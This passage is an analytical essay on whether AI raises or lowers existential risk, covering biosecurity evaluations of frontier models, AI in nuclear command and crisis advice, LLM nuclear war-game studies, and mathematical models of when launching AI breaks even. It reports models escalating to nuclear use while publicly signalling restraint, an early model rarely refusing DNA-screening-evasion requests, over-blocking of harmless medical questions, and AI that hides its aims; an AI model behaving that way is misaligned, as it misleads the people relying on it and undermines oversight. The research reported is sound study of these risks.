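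Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology troubleshooting test, on which human experts average 0.221. But specialists who used it found mistakes that the score doesn't reflect. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten, and some figures were guesses. People who knew the subject tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward. This fits the laboratory trial fairly well, and it suggests that skilled users, who matter most for existential risk, may get more out of these models than novices do.

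Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for the next version, released in November. Teams had 16 hours for a research exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 participants thought it would have been impossible in that time without the model. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the second threshold, but he isn't convinced that such testing would give advance warning of a model that did cross it. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines more broadly how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk.

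OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no sudden jump in biological ability over earlier models in the stronger of the two. It also found that one early version, with the outer layer of filters off, rarely refused requests related to evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, but the episode shows that a protection can disappear unnoticed between one model and the next.

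Anthropic and OpenAI now give different users different levels of access. Anthropic sells its latest model to the public as Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards, and lets biomedical organisations apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its life-science model (OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026)). If the vetting works, defenders get better tools than attackers. But filters broad enough to stop every attacker would also hinder many doctors and vaccine researchers. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filters on an earlier version of Fable, which had been passing harmless questions about symptoms and test results to a weaker model. The change cut such diversions by about 85% (Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)).

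In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude, its family of models, for research that could have supported biological weapons. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that the users had hidden which countries they were in. That is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone was building a weapon. Gounder stresses that Anthropic blocked the work without any law requiring it to. A company's filters also don't prevent misuse of models that anyone can download and alter.

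### Why misuse can come first

An attacker can use a new AI capability as soon as he gets a model that has it, but a vaccine developer with the same model still has to run trials, win approval and build up production. Bostrom argues that systems just short of AGI might spread the ability to make new and deadlier bioweapons, while their medical benefits would take a long time to reach most people. He concludes that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. He sees this as a reason not to wait long before deploying full AGI, since the dangerous period lasts until something better arrives. A critic could use the same premise to argue for stopping well short of near-AGI systems.

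The length of the gap before AI-built defences arrive matters a great deal. Suppose that AI raises the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, as the 2025 specialists feared, and that the defences cut it to 0.1% after five years (the 0.1% and the five years are invented). The gap adds about 6 percentage points of risk, and each later year removes 0.2 points, so the defences need about 30 years to offset the added risk. If safeguards hold the yearly risk at 0.4% during the gap, it adds only half a point, which the defences offset in two and a half years. On these figures, limiting the risk during the gap lowers total risk far more than making the eventual defences slightly better.

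### Can defence win in the long run?

The best reason to think AI could make pandemics less dangerous is that some defences work against almost any germ. Filtered air, germicidal ultraviolet light and good masks don't depend on knowing what an attacker has made. Covid spread surprisingly little on airliners, probably because they filter their cabin air so well. If offices, schools and hospitals had air as clean, a new virus would spread more slowly even before anyone knew it existed. Research on clean air also teaches an attacker very little, unlike research on viruses. And very few people want to kill millions of strangers, while nearly everyone wants protection, so defenders should have more money and talent than attackers.

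Ord's critics point out that extinction is also much harder to cause than an ordinary pandemic. An attacker would have to reach even people on remote islands and in sealed shelters, so AI could make pandemics more common without making extinction much more likely.

However, an attacker chooses the pathogen and the moment, and might choose one that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill. Providing clean air in the world's buildings would take decades of construction at the present pace. Most of that work depends more on money and builders than on AI, so only part of the credit would belong to AI if it happens. Defence may well win eventually, but a single bad enough plague before then would make that irrelevant.

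### The net effect so far

Today's AI has probably changed the danger from pandemics only a little, and probably for the worse. Its best protective results are in design, which was already the quickest part of the response to Covid. On the harmful side, the only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, but it tested models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones are already useful to experts. Forecasters who considered more capable models expected the risk to rise unless safeguards also improved. No known epidemic has come from AI assistance, but if the risk is 1.5% a year, we would not expect to have seen one yet.

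A future superintelligence might be very different from today's systems. Bostrom suggests that an aligned one could counter new bioweapons, and it might also run factories and laboratories far faster than people can. Neither a 2025 trial of novices nor a batch of promising antibodies can show whether it would do these things. So step 2 of the argument could be true of superintelligence but false of the systems that come before it. Anyone who relies on step 2 has to count the plagues those earlier systems make possible as part of AI's own risk.

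## Does AI make nuclear war and other catastrophes more or less likely?

On Ord's estimates, abolishing nuclear war would directly remove very little existential risk. Such a war could kill billions of people, but nobody has shown how one fought with today's arsenals would kill everyone. It could still make other dangers worse, for instance if the governments involved turned to biological weapons or rushed to deploy untested AI. Ord calls such conditions existential risk factors. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing AI may be one too, partly because the perception of an AI arms race between great powers could make conflict more likely. They grant that AI could also help people deal with existential risks, and they don't try to estimate the net effect.

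### How AI might prevent a nuclear war

In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were approaching and rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system had glitches and correctly reported a false alarm (World Economic Forum, 2018). AI that compared satellite, radar and other data might catch a mistake like that before anyone had to guess. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) lists better strategic warning among AI's effects. But no public evidence shows that AI has made a working nuclear warning system more reliable, and designers have no data from real nuclear missile attacks to train it on.

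Fewer false alarms might not reduce the risk of a mistaken nuclear launch if people trusted the remaining alarms more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real attack has a one-in-a-million chance on any given day, and that a warning system gives a false alarm once every 10,000 days. If it never misses a real attack, about one alarm in 100 is real. If AI cuts false alarms to a tenth, about one alarm in 11 is real, so most are still false. If commanders then become twenty times more likely to act on an alarm because they trust the new system, the risk of launching by mistake doubles.

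AI could also help inspectors check that countries are keeping to a treaty, by searching satellite pictures for new missile silos or hidden factories. This is plausible because computers recognise images well and analysts have more pictures than they can examine. But a government could use the same technology to find out what makes its own sites detectable, and the subtitle of *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a technological arms race for "(in)visibility". There is also less to verify for now, because New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026.

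*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) adds less ambitious uses of AI, such as predicting when equipment will fail and guarding against accidental or unauthorised launches. These seem sensible, though better maintenance doesn't make a deliberate war less likely.

The most ambitious hope is that AI could give leaders better advice in a crisis or help them strike a bargain. Wars often start because each side misjudges how strong or determined the other is, or can't trust the other's promises. A good AI adviser might predict how a rival would interpret a troop movement, or find a compromise that nobody had considered. But nobody has shown that AI advice makes leaders less likely to go to war. AI might also do little to reduce distrust, because a leader who doubts that a rival will keep an agreement may have good reason to.

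### How AI might cause one

Militaries already use AI around nuclear weapons. The commander of US nuclear forces told Congress in March that AI was now integral to the command's mission, helping it analyse large amounts of data (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, fears that faster analysis will lead to faster decisions and leave less time to question them. A president with only minutes to respond might have to choose from a list of targets that software had drawn up.

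He also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgement. There is good evidence for this from aviation and medicine, and some from war. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft after mistaking them for enemy missiles. The evidence that automation bias would affect nuclear decisions is indirect, because nobody can run the experiment.

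Hackers could also feed false data to AI in a command system. Where the same networks serve nuclear and conventional forces, as the Pentagon plans, a government might mistake an attack on its conventional forces for an attempt to disable its nuclear ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that AI could improve cybersecurity but warns that an adversary could use it against command and control. No one outside the governments concerned can say which effect is larger.

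Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, so countries hide some of their weapons on submarines or mobile launchers. If AI could find these weapons by combining data from many sensors, their owner might fear losing them and decide to fire first, or build more. But to prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find nearly all of them. If AI had a 90% chance of locating each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would find all ten only about 35% of the time, and one surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads. There is no public evidence that any country can do even this well, but a frightened government might act on what it thinks its rival can do.

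A rival's progress in AI could be a reason for war. If one country seemed about to build superintelligence, others might expect to lose their independence, or fear that nobody could control the system. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using this fear for deterrence. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any country that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threat of sabotage might discourage the bid, but carrying it out might start a war if the target retaliated.

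Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that it is dangerous for countries to expect that whoever builds AGI first will gain a lasting advantage. They favor making AI systems resilient, so that countries have less to fear from falling behind or being attacked.

The worry has some historical support. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007 to stop its enemies from getting nuclear weapons. However, neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and no country is known to have bombed a rival's AI laboratory. Still, the worry is a problem for anyone who wants superintelligence to protect humanity, because the more powerful people expect it to be, the more reason its builder's rivals have to stop it. If they go to war before it is finished, humanity suffers the war without getting the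 protection, and the war counts as part of AI's own risk.

### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can't observe AI in a real nuclear crisis, so they test it in simulated ones. Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the best-known experiment in February 2026. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but militaries already use language models to support decisions, and he expects that use to grow.

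Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, based loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the crisis and predicted the opponent's move. They then chose a public signal and a private action at the same time, so a model could announce restraint but still attack. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

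In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets. In 16 games, the crisis reached threats of strategic strikes, which are aimed at the enemy's homeland. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a rule randomly made some moves more extreme to represent accidents and misunderstandings. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, however badly it was losing. Nuclear threats didn't work very well, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

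Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Against the other models, it lost every game that had no deadline and usually went no further than nuclear posturing, so a safety test without a deadline would have made it look almost harmless. When the scenario set a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them.

The rules explain some of this aggression. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Earlier turns therefore gave a model evidence that restraint lost territory. Real leaders also lose ground by backing down, but they and their families have to live in the country afterwards. The accident rule could make moves more extreme but never milder, and *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, notes that accidents caused two of the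 three all-out wars. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every result.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that such games can teach people about language models but not about how human leaders would behave. They aren't surprised that the models escalated, because nuclear strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it. They express their doubts in private, so a model trained on the public texts learns mostly the threats.

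*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found more caution. It gave eight models 151 scenarios with many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a game averaged about 16 turns and each turn gave the model another chance to use the weapons. Still, a model can evidently be restrained when it answers a single question and much less restrained under continued pressure from an opponent.

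The models' answers were also inconsistent, which would give a president reason to doubt their advice. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Jensen and colleagues also asked the models whether to cooperate with arms control agreements, which is relevant to whether AI could help countries bargain. GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time, and the most cooperative model agreed in 59% of its answers. These results may understate how often the models would support some form of cooperation, because they could only accept or refuse. When the researchers let the models propose something else in a small sample of cases, they did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 proposals were for cooperation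 with conditions, which is probably what most human negotiators would have proposed.

Neither experiment compared the models with people. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Max Lamparth and others, which found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options. Users may be able to reduce some of this aggression. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple changes to a model's instructions and to the randomness of its output reduced escalation in a war game, though it tested only one small model. The experiments give good reason not to trust today's models as advisers in a nuclear crisis. They don't show that AI advice would make war more likely, because none of them tested how a human leader would respond to it.

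### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements. At a treaty conference in May 2026, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" whenever the president decides to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Russia told the same conference that human judgement plays a decisive role. Britain and France affirmed the principle in 2022, China affirmed it jointly with the United States in 2024, and India made its own statement in February 2026. Pakistan supports the principle and wants every nuclear power to adopt it.

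These are policy statements with no agreed definition of human control, and the major nuclear powers aren't discussing how to put it into practice. Those powers have been less willing to support a common text. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which calls for human control of nuclear command systems that use AI. In the committee vote, the United Nations recorded 118 countries in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, notes that no nuclear-armed country supported the resolution.

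On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons again urged nuclear-armed countries to keep all weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

If governments keep these promises, an AI won't launch a nuclear war by itself. But the promises do much less to protect against bad advice from AI. A president could personally order a launch after software misidentified an attack and ranked the possible replies, and the promises would still be kept because a human gave the order.

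### Asteroids, volcanoes, climate and unknown inventions

For the other catastrophes, AI can help only if it supplies whatever people lack.

Money is the main limit on asteroid defence. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and in 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. AI can pick out faint objects in telescope images, but somebody still has to pay for the telescopes and have a spacecraft ready.

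Supervolcanoes are harder, because nobody can reliably predict a huge eruption years ahead or knows how to stop one. AI may get more warning out of earthquake and gas measurements, but it has no recorded example of the largest kind of eruption to learn from, since the last one was about 26,000 years ago. Storing food, or planning how to grow it with little sunlight, would help even without a prediction, and that again depends on funding.

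Scientists already know enough about climate change to say what governments should do. In 2021 the UN's climate panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause 2.5–4°C of warming, a narrower range than its earlier 1.5–4.5°C. Better models could narrow it further, but the main obstacles are a lack of political agreement and a lack of money to replace fossil fuels. AI could help indirectly by making clean energy cheaper, so that countries would give up less by cutting emissions. But its data centres also use a great deal of electricity.

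The main difficulty with technologies that nobody has invented yet is predicting them. AI might identify a dangerous discovery before anyone makes it, but it might also make the discovery itself. If AI compressed a century of inventions into ten years, governments would have a tenth of the time to prepare for each danger, unless AI sped up their preparations as well. Unforeseen dangers make up a large part of Ord's estimate of total existential risk, so AI's effect on them matters more than anything it could do about asteroids or volcanoes. There is also the least evidence about this effect, because the technologies don't exist yet.

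### Attack and defence in software security

In software security, the same AI can help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it or help a criminal break in.

A criminal can use a software flaw straight away, but the software's owner has to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything else and get users to install it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if AI systems that hack well become widespread, rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe.

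Vaccine developers face a similar delay. Software should be easier to defend, because a company can send one repair to millions of computers overnight. If defenders fall behind even in software, they will probably fall further behind where defence requires factories or new buildings. There is some hope for software in the long run, because a repaired flaw usually stays repaired and developers can use AI to look for flaws before they release a program, when no attacker can reach it.

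None of this applies well to nuclear war. A bank can recover from a hack and improve its security, but a country may not survive its first mistake with nuclear weapons. Better defence against nuclear weapons can also be dangerous, whereas one bank's better security doesn't threaten other banks. If AI were about to give one country a nearly perfect missile shield, its rivals might attack before the shield was ready, because afterwards they could no longer count on being able to retaliate.

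## When would building AI lower the total risk?

So far, AI's effect on plagues, wars and other catastrophes looks mixed. Even if some future AI would protect humanity very well, building it could still raise the total risk over the next few decades, because the danger comes at launch, while the protection adds up year by year.

### How long the protection takes to outweigh the risk

Let *h* be the background hazard rate, and *k* the lower rate once AI is protecting humanity. Let *p* be the chance that building the AI causes an existential catastrophe. For simplicity, assume that humanity runs the risk *p* only once, at the launch, and that *h* and *k* never change.

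Without AI, the chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−*hT*). With AI, humanity has to survive the launch and then *T* years of the remaining dangers, so the chance is (1 − *p*)e^(−*kT*). The two are equal when

*T* = −ln(1 − *p*) / (*h* − *k*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the *break-even horizon*, the time after which humanity is likelier to have survived with AI than without it. When *p* is small, it is roughly *p* divided by the yearly reduction in risk. If *k* is no lower than *h*, AI never breaks even.

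Suppose that *h* is 0.1% a year, close to what Ord's estimates imply for everything except AI, and that AI would cut it to 0.01%. The break-even horizon is then about 117 years if *p* is 10% and about 22 years if *p* is 2%.

| Years after launch | Survival without AI | With AI, *p* = 10% | With AI, *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 89.9% | 97.9% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 89.6% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 89.1% | 97.0% |
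| 200 | 81.9% | 88.2% | 96.1% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 81.4% | 88.7% |

If AI removed all the background risk instead of nine-tenths of it, the time needed to offset the launch risk would fall only from 117 years to 105. Halving *p* to 5% would cut the 117 years to 57. The size of the background risk matters just as much. If *h* were 0.01% and AI still removed nine-tenths of it, offsetting a 10% launch risk would take more than 1,100 years. The superforecasters put the risk at 1% if AGI arrives, and at 0.62% from everything else by 2100. With those figures, even an AI that removed all the background risk would need about 125 years to offset its own.

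Two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether AI lowers the total risk, because one is thinking about 2100 and the other about the year 3000. One way to avoid picking a date is to compare how long humanity would last on average. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, that is 1,000 years. If AI has a 10% launch risk but then cuts the hazard to 0.01% a year, the average is 90% of 10,000 years, or 9,000 years. By that measure, building AI would be worthwhile at any launch risk below 90%. But most of those 9,000 years are in the distant future, and the calculation assumes that AI would protect humanity equally well for millennia, which nobody can guarantee.

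### Launch now, or wait?

The break-even formula compares building AI now with never building it, but people could also wait until it is safer. Waiting is worthwhile if the safety gained outweighs the extra exposure to danger, a condition that Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits to Binder (2021) and Bostrom.

Binder's model assumes that a successful launch ends all existential risk (*k* is zero) and that a failed launch kills everyone. The only aim in the model is to make eventual success as likely as possible.

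1. If humanity launches after *t* years, it has to survive the wait, with probability e^(−*ht*), and then the launch, with probability 1 − *p*. Its overall chance of success is the product of the two.
2. Waiting another year adds a risk *h* that some other catastrophe comes first. This costs *h* × (1 − *p*), because humanity loses only the chance of success that it had.
3. The same year of safety work lowers *p*. If *p* falls at a rate *d* per year, the gain is *d* × *p*.
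4. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the cost. They are equal, and it is time to launch, when *p* = *h*/(*h* + *d*).

If safety work lowers AI risk by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1%, humanity should launch when *p* has fallen to about 1%. If the background hazard is 1%, humanity should launch when *p* has fallen to about 9%.

Suppose that AI risk starts at 10% and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Humanity should then wait about 23 years before launching. The wait carries a background risk of about 2.3%, and the launch risk will by then have fallen to 1%, for a total of a little over 3%. Launching at once would carry a 10% risk, about three times as high. That would be a serious mistake, though still better in the long run than never launching, since a constant hazard eventually makes extinction certain.

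In the model, slower progress on safety raises the risk at which humanity should launch. If safety work lowered *p* by only 1% a year, waiting would achieve much less, and humanity should launch once *p* fell to 9%, even with a background hazard of 0.1%. If safety work achieved nothing, humanity should launch immediately, however dangerous the AI. This absurd-sounding result follows from caring only about permanent safety. Anyone who also values the centuries that humanity could expect to have without AI should be more cautious.

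*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes the same comparison with a different guess about safety work. McAleese put the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 at 50%, and supposed that each year of research would remove about one percentage point. Ord's estimates for the other dangers come to roughly a tenth of a percentage point a year, so waiting would remove about ten times as much risk as it added. McAleese stressed that his figures were very uncertain. The comparison also depends on people using the extra years for safety research. If companies instead used the delay to make their systems more powerful, *p* might not fall at all.

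### Why the people deciding may launch too early

Binder warned that the decision-maker may have a different *h* in mind. A government that fears a nuclear attack may care mainly about its own survival, and its chance of being destroyed in a given year can be much higher than humanity's. If it puts that chance at 1%, it will launch the AI when AI risk falls to 9%, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until that risk falls to 1%.

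For the same reason, Binder thought that spreading a new safety technique could sometimes increase existential risk. Suppose AI risk is 12%, so the government holds back, and then a new technique cuts the risk to 8%. The government launches, exposing humanity to an 8% risk, when it should have waited to reduce the risk further. But the technique does harm only if something would otherwise have stopped the government from launching. If ordinary safety work would have cut the risk to 9% within three years, the government would have launched anyway, and the technique leaves humanity slightly better off.

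Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that self-interest doesn't make governments cautious enough in a race to deploy AGI, even though a launch that kills everyone would kill them too. Tan models two rivals competing for a prize that goes almost entirely to whoever deploys first. If the AGI goes wrong, it ruins both rivals, whichever one deployed it. Each rival therefore expects the same possible catastrophe whether or not it goes first, so only the prize affects its decision, and making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race. Each rival also counts only its own loss, which is half the loss to the pair.

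The catastrophe cancels out only if each side expects the other to deploy anyway, at the same risk. If one side's restraint would lead the other to hold back, the catastrophe affects the decision again. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race has begun, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is larger than the advantage of going first. So whether fear of catastrophe restrains rivals may depend on whether they think the race has already begun.

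### Does faster progress make humanity safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider technology in general, not only AI. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, and humanity passes through each level once. The risk at each level is roughly the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. Suppose, with invented figures, that one stage of development carries a hazard of 0.3% a year. The chance of catastrophe during that stage is about 14% if humanity takes 50 years to get through it, and about 7% if it takes 25.

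Faster progress can make the next few years more dangerous because it brings forward the worst stages, but it also ends those stages sooner and brings forward the safer ones that follow. Stopping would be the worst choice, since humanity would stay exposed to the same hazard until catastrophe struck. Going back to a safer time wouldn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that if a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dangerous discoveries of the past century again.

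This reasoning works only if later technology becomes safe enough, quickly enough. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. Faster progress could still bring it sooner, which would matter a great deal to the people who would otherwise have lived in between.

The result also assumes that all technologies speed up together, both protective ones like vaccines and dangerous ones like viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards improve on a fixed timetable, but people can choose how fast dangerous technology advances. If it advances slowly, the total risk stays finite and humanity may survive forever, but if it advances fast enough, the safeguards can't keep up and catastrophe becomes certain.

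Advanced AI is unlikely to speed everything up equally. It may make designing a virus much faster without doing the same for clinical trials or the construction work needed to clean the air in old buildings. So anyone who uses this result to defend AI has to show that AI speeds up protection at least roughly as much as danger.

Faster progress is less likely to reduce transition risk. If each invention carries the same danger whenever it appears, inventing things faster leaves the total risk unchanged. If rushing makes each invention more dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to test it, faster progress raises the total. For example, if the yearly hazard grows with the square of the speed, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles.

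Good policy can weaken this effect. When several risky experiments happen at once, one safety measure may cover them all. Monitoring sewage for new diseases costs about the same whether one laboratory works with viruses or ten do. But every laboratory needs its own safety equipment, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard the overall effect of speed on transition risk as ambiguous. They also say their results are no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because much of the safety in their models comes from regulation.

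In the December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, takes this to mean that leaders should show their caution by steering rather than braking. That doesn't follow, because the safest growth rate can be well above zero and still be lower than today's.

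A simple invented case shows why. The background hazard is 0.1% a year. New inventions add 0.4% a year at today's speed, and the risk they add each year grows with the square of the speed. At today's speed, a year's worth of progress carries 0.5 percentage points of risk. At half speed, the same progress takes two years, in which the background adds 0.2 points and inventions add another 0.2. That total of 0.4 points is the lowest possible at any speed. If inventions added only 0.025% a year at today's speed, it would be safest to go twice as fast. Both results fit the revised paper, so people can't choose between speeding up and slowing down without estimating how dangerous the inventions are, which is what they disagree about for advanced AI.

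### Would the danger pass anyway?

The idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a short dangerous period before a much safer one, is central to many arguments about existential risk. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people have mostly assumed it. According to Harris's *Summary* (2023), Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* takes the hypothesis to mean fewer than 50 centuries of elevated risk, followed by a risk below 1% a century. Thorstad is not convinced by arguments that growing wisdom, greater wealth or settling other planets would make humanity that safe. For example, settling other planets would offer little protection from engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

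Thorstad set aside the possibility that AI would end the time of perils when he argued about the value of reducing existential risk. In the comments on the summary, one reader complained that this left out the main reason people believe the time of perils will end. A second reader replied that an AI which reduced every risk to almost nothing, forever, was wishful thinking. The second reader calculated that if AI permanently halved a risk of 20% a century, humanity could expect about nine more centuries instead of four, which would be a great achievement but wouldn't give humanity a long future.

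The running example's hazard of 0.01% a year is about 1% a century, which is right at Thorstad's limit. Even at that rate, the chance of surviving 100,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against using cumulative risk when the risk in each period is what matters, and against ignoring background risk. An AI that kept humanity safe through this century would do little for people in the distant future unless risk also stayed low in later centuries.

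Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporters have largely asserted that we live in a time of perils without defending the claim strongly. They argue that wealth could end this period. When people are poor, they accept dangerous technologies for the sake of higher living standards. As they get richer, buying more matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have also proposed it for pollution.

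Thorstad considers this the best argument for the time of perils, but he made three criticisms of an earlier version by Aschenbrenner. That version attributed risk to consumption, though it probably comes more from technology. It assumed that enough work on safety would control the dangers. And it described what societies ought to do, which they may not do. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard rate unless policy holds it down, which answers the first criticism. The other two still apply, because the new model assumes that a society could lower the hazard rate by spending all the proceeds of growth on safety, and that governments balance safety against consumption optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could overturn their result.

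Their simulation also gives some idea of how much AI risk this kind of safety would justify. In it, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and rises for about 25 more years before falling, and humanity's long-run chance of survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If AI provided only that jump, it would justify a launch risk of at most 1.1%. If it ended all danger at once, it would justify a risk of up to 35%. So whether a 10% risk would be acceptable depends on whether AI only speeds up ordinary progress or reduces the danger much more than that.

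The argument for AI also depends on the danger lasting a long time without it. Suppose that the background hazard would fall from 0.1% to 0.01% on its own in 50 years, because of treaties, vaccines or greater wealth. AI would then just bring that drop forward, and it would lower the total risk only if its own risk were below about 4.4%. At a launch risk of 10%, it would not break even over any horizon. A supporter therefore has to be quite pessimistic about the world without AI and quite optimistic about the world with it. Both views may be right, but they need separate evidence.

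### What if the AI risk keeps coming back?

All these calculations assume that humanity faces the risk of building AI only once, but companies keep releasing new models. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, as in Häggström's warning, each one would push the break-even horizon further away. In the running example, it takes about 22 years of protection to offset a single 2% risk, and another 22 to offset a second. If companies took such a risk every 20 years, AI would never break even. If they released ten powerful models a year, each would have to carry a risk below about 1 in 11,000 for the protection to outweigh the combined risk.

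Assuming that the risks are independent is probably too pessimistic. If one model turns out to be safe, another built in a similar way is likely to be safe too. Developers may also learn from each release. If the first model carried a 2% risk and each later model carried half the risk of the one before it, the total risk would never exceed about 4%. But the models are also becoming more powerful, and past success is weaker evidence of safety if a training method that worked on a weak system could fail on one capable enough to hide its aims.

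Some proposals for regulating AI treat its risk as continuous. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that governments might require each company to keep its existential risk below 1% per month. A company at that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year. Three such companies together would run a risk of about 30%, which in the running example would take roughly 400 years of protection to offset.

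In Gan's model, every month that a powerful AI system runs adds some risk, and so does every step to a more powerful one. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which raises the risk from running the systems but doesn't change the risk from the steps. A delay therefore helps only if people learn enough from it. In this model, the risk of waiting comes from the AI that companies have already built, whereas in Binder's it comes from other dangers, such as plagues and wars.

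Gan illustrates this with the AI Futures Project's judgement that an 18-month sprint, from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything, would carry a 75% risk of losing control. At the start, a one-month pause is well worth taking, because the current model is fairly safe and almost all the danger lies ahead. By about month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the model in use is so dangerous that another month with it adds more risk than the research removes. These figures rest on one group's opinions, not measurements, but the pattern would be similar with a lower overall risk. If the pattern is right, pauses meant to make AI safer should come early in the sprint.

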